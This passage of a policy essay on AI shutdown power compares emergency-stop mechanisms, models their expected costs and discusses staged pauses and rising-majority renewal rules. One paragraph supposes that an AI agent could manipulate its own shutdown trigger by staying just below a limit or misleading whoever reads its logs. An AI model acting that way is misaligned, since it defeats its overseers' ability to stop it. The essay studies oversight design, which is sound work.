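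A possible compromise is to give the states without chips one shared key under a 4-of-5 rule. They could stop the chips with the support of one chip-owning state, but acting alone they couldn't extort money from the others. They would need a way to choose a representative, and a large buyer of AI services might still put pressure on that person.

Their representative would also need to know what the chips were doing. Sastry and colleagues point out that people voting on a training run need details that its developer may want to keep secret. They suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that could let a developer prove a statement about a run without revealing anything else. Such a proof might show that a run had stayed below an agreed computing limit. Proving that the resulting model was safe would be far harder, because nobody has a precise definition of "safe".

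## What the cases share and how the setting should decide

A reactor's control rods fall within seconds, while a chip licence could take days to expire. Neither mechanism would work well in the other's place. The table compares the nine cases on the six criteria. The ratings are rough judgements, and the last two rows describe proposals that nobody has put into practice.

| Case | Predictability | Rigidity | Speed | Risk of capture | Representativeness | Main costs |
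|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trips | High | High | Seconds | Low, though staff can bypass sensors | Low; a regulator acts for the public | Lost electricity |
| Stock-market halts | High | High | Seconds | Low, though traders can plan around thresholds | Low; exchanges and regulators set the rule | Lost trading time, possible rush to sell |
| Internet shutdowns | Low | Low | Hours | Very high | Very low | Lost income, health care and news |
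| Assembly lines | Medium | Low | Under a minute | Low | Workers only | Team leaders' time |
| Blockchain pauses | Medium | Varies; some powers expire too early | Half an hour to weeks | Medium | Token-holders, often not depositors | Blocked trading, distrust |
| OpenAI's stop in July 2026 | Low | Low | Hours to begin, days to finish | Medium; the company pays for each pause | Very low | Lost research |
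| Order against Claude Fable 5 | Very low | Medium | Hours | High | Very low | Lost service, investors' doubts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Medium | Medium | Slow, since it requires a past incident | Medium to high | Low | Building the switch, lost service |
| Chip licences | Medium | High | Days | Depends on how many must sign | Depends on who holds keys | New chips, accidental stops |

### Patterns and exceptions

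The mechanisms with fixed rules are the most predictable and the most rigid. But giving an official discretion doesn't guarantee that the shutdown will fit the situation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have written the Fable order more narrowly, but he wrote it so broadly that Americans lost access too.

How fast a shutdown happens depends less on how many people have the power to stop the system than on whether they have to agree first. Thousands of Toyota workers can call for a stop, and each gets a response within seconds. OpenAI could act alone, yet 22 days passed between its first security alert and the first test it stopped.

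The holder's interests largely determine the kind of mistake to expect. Uganda's government gained from silencing its opponents, which made false stops likely. OpenAI loses research time whenever it pauses, which makes missed stops more likely.

The mechanisms are weakest on representativeness. None of the seven already in use gives a formal say to everyone who bears the consequences. Spreading control more widely doesn't fix this by itself, because the new holders may come from the same group as the old ones.

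Most of the mechanisms also handle restarts badly. The main exception is the stock market, which reopens on a fixed timetable. American reactor operators improved their restart rules after Salem.

These patterns come from a small set of cases skewed towards disasters and scandals, which leave long records. A danger that someone stopped quietly may not have been recorded at all.

### Six features of the setting

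The time available for a decision depends on how fast harm grows. If harm doubles every τ minutes, a delay of T minutes multiplies it by 2^(T/τ). When harm doubles every 10 minutes, a 30-minute delay multiplies it by 8, and a three-hour delay would multiply it by about 260,000 if it could keep growing that long. When harm doubles weekly, a three-day delay for a vote multiplies it by only about 1.35. If a fourfold increase is tolerable, the decision can take two doubling times, which is 20 minutes in the first case and two weeks in the second.

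Some harm happens in a single step, so even an instant stop comes too late. Elem and Talmon give the example of blockchain attacks that use flash loans, which can be over within one block of transactions. The Credible Layer, a system the Linea network adopted in January 2026, simulates each transaction first and drops any that would break a rule the project has written. One such rule forbids a single transaction from pushing a healthy loan account into forced sale. Elem and Talmon say that this design produces no false positives, but that is true only if the rules never forbid anything legitimate.

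A fixed rule works well only if the quantity it tracks is a good measure of the danger. Where no single number measures the danger well, officials can still publish the factors they will consider. Elem and Talmon recommended that the Gnosis blockchain community do this and agree on thresholds and weights before any incident.

Written criteria have limits, though. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman (2004) argues that legal definitions can't restrain a president by themselves, because a president can always find lawyers to stretch them. He was writing about government powers after terrorist attacks, but the "loss-of-control scenario" in the AI Kill Switch Act has the same weakness. When a danger is hard to define, who has to agree to the stop matters more than how carefully the trigger is worded.

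The more harm a false stop does, the surer anyone needs to be of the danger before stopping a system. The thresholds worked out for assembly lines and for OpenAI's alarms follow the same rule. If missing a danger does R times as much harm as stopping needlessly, a stop is worthwhile when the chance of real danger exceeds 1/(R + 1). If the two harms were equal for a hospital's AI service (R = 1), the chance would have to exceed 50%. A needless stop does less harm if people can quickly undo it, which lowers the threshold.

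Designers should also ask who would gain from misusing the power. In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not choose himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. Giving up a power after using it also helps prevent misuse. After StakeWise's emergency council recovered stolen tokens in November 2025, the project's team started a vote on renouncing the power the council had used.

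Who takes part in a shutdown decision should depend on how widely the effects fall. One manager can reasonably stop an agent whose failure would hurt only the manager's company. But when hospitals in many countries use a model, the people who lose it and the people it endangers may live far from whoever gives the order. They can't all vote within an hour, but their representatives can help decide whether to keep the model off for months.

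The last feature is whether the system can influence the trigger for its own shutdown. An AI agent might do this by staying just below a limit or misleading the person who reads its logs. The more a system can do this, the more the shutdown decision should rely on evidence from outside it, such as from the network it uses or the company it is attacking.

These features often favour different kinds of control. For example, an agent can do harm within minutes in a way that nobody knows how to measure, so waiting for a person is risky, but so is trusting a fixed rule.

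### Adding missed, false and abusive stops to the formula

Elem and Talmon's cost formula includes the price of delay but has no terms for false or abusive stops. The version below is our own extension, and nobody has tested it on real incidents:

- Expected yearly cost = S + p × [(1 − m) × (H + c) + m × L] + f × c + a × A

S is the standing cost, and p is the number of real dangers expected each year. The arrangement misses a share m of these dangers, and each missed danger does harm L. When it stops the system in response to a real danger, harm H (at most L) has already occurred, and the stop costs c. The yearly number of false stops is f, and each also costs c. The yearly number of abusive stops is a, and each does harm A.

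The three settings below show how the formula works. All the inputs are illustrative guesses, and the standing cost is zero throughout.

| Input | Company's research agent | Widely used AI service | Worldwide halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangers a year (p) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Harm at the first sign of danger | $10,000 | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Time for harm to double | 10 minutes | 1 day | 1 month |
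| Harm if nobody stops it (L) | $10 million | $10 billion | $50 trillion |
| Cost of one stop (c) | $500 | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| Harm from one abusive stop (A) | None | $2 billion | $2 trillion |

The next table compares possible holders, assuming that each has the technical means to stop the system:

| Setting | Who decides | Time to stop | Dangers missed | False stops a year | Abusive stops a year | Expected yearly cost |
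|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Fixed rule | 1 minute | 10% | 200 | 0 | $2.1 million |
| Research agent | On-call engineer | 1 hour | 10% | 20 | 0 | $3.2 million |
| Research agent | Three of five managers | 3 hours | 10% | 2 | 0 | $20 million |
| AI service | Fixed rule | At once | 30% | 2 | 0 | $815 million |
| AI service | One agency | 1 day | 20% | 0.1 | 0.05 | $529 million |
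| AI service | Agency and outside panel together | 3 days | 30% | 0.02 | 0.005 | $637 million |
| Training | Fixed rule | At once | 80% | 0.1 | 0 | $502 billion |
| Training | One state | 1 day | 40% | 0.02 | 0.05 | $326 billion |
| Training | Several states together | 1 month | 50% | 0.005 | 0.005 | $270 billion |

With the on-call engineer, harm grows from $10,000 to $640,000 in an hour. The two yearly dangers therefore cost 2 × (0.9 × $640,500 + 0.1 × $10 million), or $3.15 million, and the 20 false stops add only $10,000.

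On these inputs, the fixed rule is the best option for the research agent, but not by much. Missed dangers account for $2 million of the rule's $2.1 million cost, so it is no longer the best option if it misses more than about 15% of dangers. If the engineer could respond in 30 minutes instead of an hour, relying on the engineer would cost almost the same as using the rule. An extra 2,000 false stops a year wouldn't change the ranking, although staff would probably switch the rule off before there were that many.

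For the AI service, a single agency does best because it misses fewer dangers than the joint decision and causes fewer false stops than the fixed rule. The agency is the better choice if it makes one abusive stop every 20 years, but if it makes more than about one every ten years, requiring the outside panel's agreement is cheaper. With better instruments, a fixed rule that missed only 10% of dangers and stopped the service falsely once every two years would cost about $270 million a year, less than either the agency or the joint decision.

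For a worldwide halt, the joint decision is the best choice when the chance of a real danger is 1% a year. Above about 2.1%, a single state becomes the better choice, because the benefit of missing fewer dangers then outweighs the greater risk of abuse. This may explain part of the disagreement over an international off switch. People who think a catastrophe is likely can prefer more concentrated power without trusting governments any more than their opponents do.

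The formula can't settle such disputes. Nobody knows the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe to within one percentage point, and an average is of little use for an event that could happen only once. The formula also adds up money regardless of whose it is, so it can't account for representativeness. Elem and Talmon list how costs differ between groups as a subject for future work. The formula is mainly useful for showing which guesses an argument depends on.

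### A quick pause followed by slower decisions

A designer doesn't have to choose one holder for the whole emergency. A staged design could have three steps:

1. A fixed rule, or any one of several people, pauses the system at once for up to an hour.
2. A named reviewer either ends the pause or extends it for up to 72 hours, giving written reasons.
3. A longer stop needs the consent of people outside the reviewer's organisation, who also set the conditions for restarting.

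Because the first pause is short, weak evidence can be enough to justify it. The people with the slowest procedures decide only once waiting for them no longer lets harm grow. Sui's validators followed a version of this order when they froze stolen money and voted on its return a week later. Liqwid, a blockchain lending project, lets its core team activate a switch with one signature within 5 to 15 minutes, but only if its price data fail. A separate group of guardians needs four signatures for its own pause.

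The design also has to specify what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. A research agent can stay off until someone reviews it, while a hospital's service might resume with its riskiest functions disabled.

If the company running the research agent keeps its fixed rule and also has an engineer who notices half of the dangers that the rule misses, an hour after they begin, the expected cost falls from $2.1 million to about $1.2 million a year. But if the engineer can also restart the agent, they may wrongly do so after the rule has caught a real danger, which is the kind of mistake OpenAI made with its restart on 7 July. If this happens in more than about 5% of the real dangers that the rule caught, the company would be better off with the rule alone.

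Not every setting needs all three steps. If harm doubles every month, it grows by only about 2% in a day, so an automatic pause would add little to a worldwide halt, and designers should concentrate on who has to agree.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

A staged design needs a way to prevent a short emergency from becoming permanent. Israel's state of emergency began in 1948, and its parliament has renewed it ever since. Ackerman points out that each renewal lasts up to a year and needs only a simple majority.

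Ackerman's solution is to require a larger majority each time. The table applies the plan to the 435 members of the US House of Representatives, assuming that all of them vote:

| Period | Approval needed | Votes in favour | Members who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | President alone | None | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 218 | 218 |
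| Next two months | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Next two months | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 348 | 88 |

Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he is not committed to the exact figures. He argues that regular votes force a public debate, and that a president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers carefully. The schedule also helps legislators who are afraid of looking weak, because they can vote for the emergency twice and then say that the danger has passed.

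South Africa has a milder version. Its parliament can begin an emergency by simple majority but needs 60% for later extensions. Ackerman notes that the governing party won 266 of 400 seats in 1999, enough to reach 60% without any other party. Poland limits emergencies to 90 days plus one extension of 60. Ackerman considers this too strict, because a government that still faces a real emergency on day 151 may break the law.

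Critics doubted that the votes would work. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, warned that after several false alarms a declaration could become an empty exercise. They also thought politicians would find it hard to tell victims' families that an attack was too small to count as an emergency. Citing research on group decisions, they added that repeated votes might push legislators towards extremes and lead the undecided to follow.

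Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, replied that much of this research concerned juries, whereas politicians deal with competing arguments every day. He added that legislators would hear from angry constituents whom the government had detained. These answers are plausible, but neither side had direct evidence, since no country had used such a schedule in full.

Another critic, Cole (2004), objected in *The Priority of Morality* that different powers may need different time limits. Ackerman prefers a single vote on the whole package so that voters know whom to hold responsible. His argument for a single vote is weaker for AI, where one order might both shut down a model and suspend individual accounts. Officials could have good evidence for one part and none for the other, so a reviewer should be able to end each part separately.

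The most practical objection is that officials can avoid the whole procedure by using other legal powers. Ackerman's plan drew this objection in an article in The New York Review of Books. Ackerman accepts that his law would be pointless if a president had stronger powers elsewhere, and wants Congress to repeal them. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same gap because it leaves the export rules in place.

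Vermeule (2006) goes further in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, arguing that Ackerman's own diagnosis rules out his remedy. If frightened politicians can't be trusted to limit emergency powers, they may not enact a law that limits those powers either. Ackerman's best hope is that they would pass the law in a calm period. Likewise, the weeks after an AI breach are probably a bad time to write a shutdown law.

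Ackerman wants emergency powers to lapse unless rising majorities renew them, because he regards the normal state, in which people keep their liberty, as the safe one. If the same rule applied to an AI shutdown, the system would be switched back on when the shutdown lapsed. Under his schedule, 88 members of the House could return a dangerous model to service after about six months by voting against renewal, even if nobody had fixed it.

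Rising majorities therefore suit shutdown powers that the holder is tempted to abuse, such as the power to shut down the internet or to issue an order against a single unpopular company. They work poorly for a halt that powerful states or companies would be eager to end. In that case, it would be better to make the restart depend on evidence, such as an independent test showing that the fault is gone, and to require wide consent only for changing the test.

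Tribe and Gudridge also said that Ackerman's regime was "short when it needs to be long", because steady work such as processing intelligence may prevent more attacks than brief emergency powers. Similarly, permanent limits on what an AI agent can access may prevent more harm than any procedure for stopping it.

### How a staged design can fail

Repeated short pauses can add up to a long stop, as they did in Manipur. An official could keep a model off three-quarters of the time by issuing 72-hour orders with a one-day gap between them.

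Ackerman proposes a remedy for this in a footnote. After an emergency that needed 80% support expires, the threshold for a new one would start at 80%, then fall to 70% after two months, then 60%, then a simple majority. An AI law could similarly require outside consent for any new order against the same model within six months after one lapses. A cap on the total, such as six days of pauses in any 60, would also cover orders issued for a new reason each time. Either rule could delay the response to a second real danger, so the outside body would need members on call.

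Reviewers who approve everything are harder to notice, because the procedure appears to work. They may depend on the official whose orders they check, or fear blame for releasing a system that later does harm. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency, and full access to documents. The opposition would propose three candidates for the chair, and the governing party would choose the one it objected to least.

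AI has no official opposition, but reviewers whom a model's users had helped to choose could check orders to stop it, and reviewers chosen by people it might harm could check requests to restart it. Organisers could also test reviewers with invented bad orders. A reviewer who rejected half of all bad orders would approve five in a row only about 3% of the time, so approving all five would suggest that a reviewer was catching fewer than half.

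Having to pay compensation can also influence reviewers. Ackerman proposes compensating innocent people detained during an emergency. A government that had to compensate customers for a wrongful shutdown would have a reason to check its evidence, though it might also hesitate when the danger was real.

Deadlocked restarts are most likely when many holders have to agree. If each of five holders independently has a 70% chance of approving a restart, a rule that needs four approvals succeeds 53% of the time, and a rule that needs three succeeds 84% of the time. Requiring fewer approvals also makes it easier to restart something dangerous. Another option is to restart in stages, as Lutnick did when he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 first. Holders who won't agree to a full restart may accept a small one, and its results would inform their next decision.

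The law should name a court or other body that must decide by a fixed date if the holders still can't agree. Until it decides, the system should stay in whichever state would do less harm if the holders turned out to be wrong.
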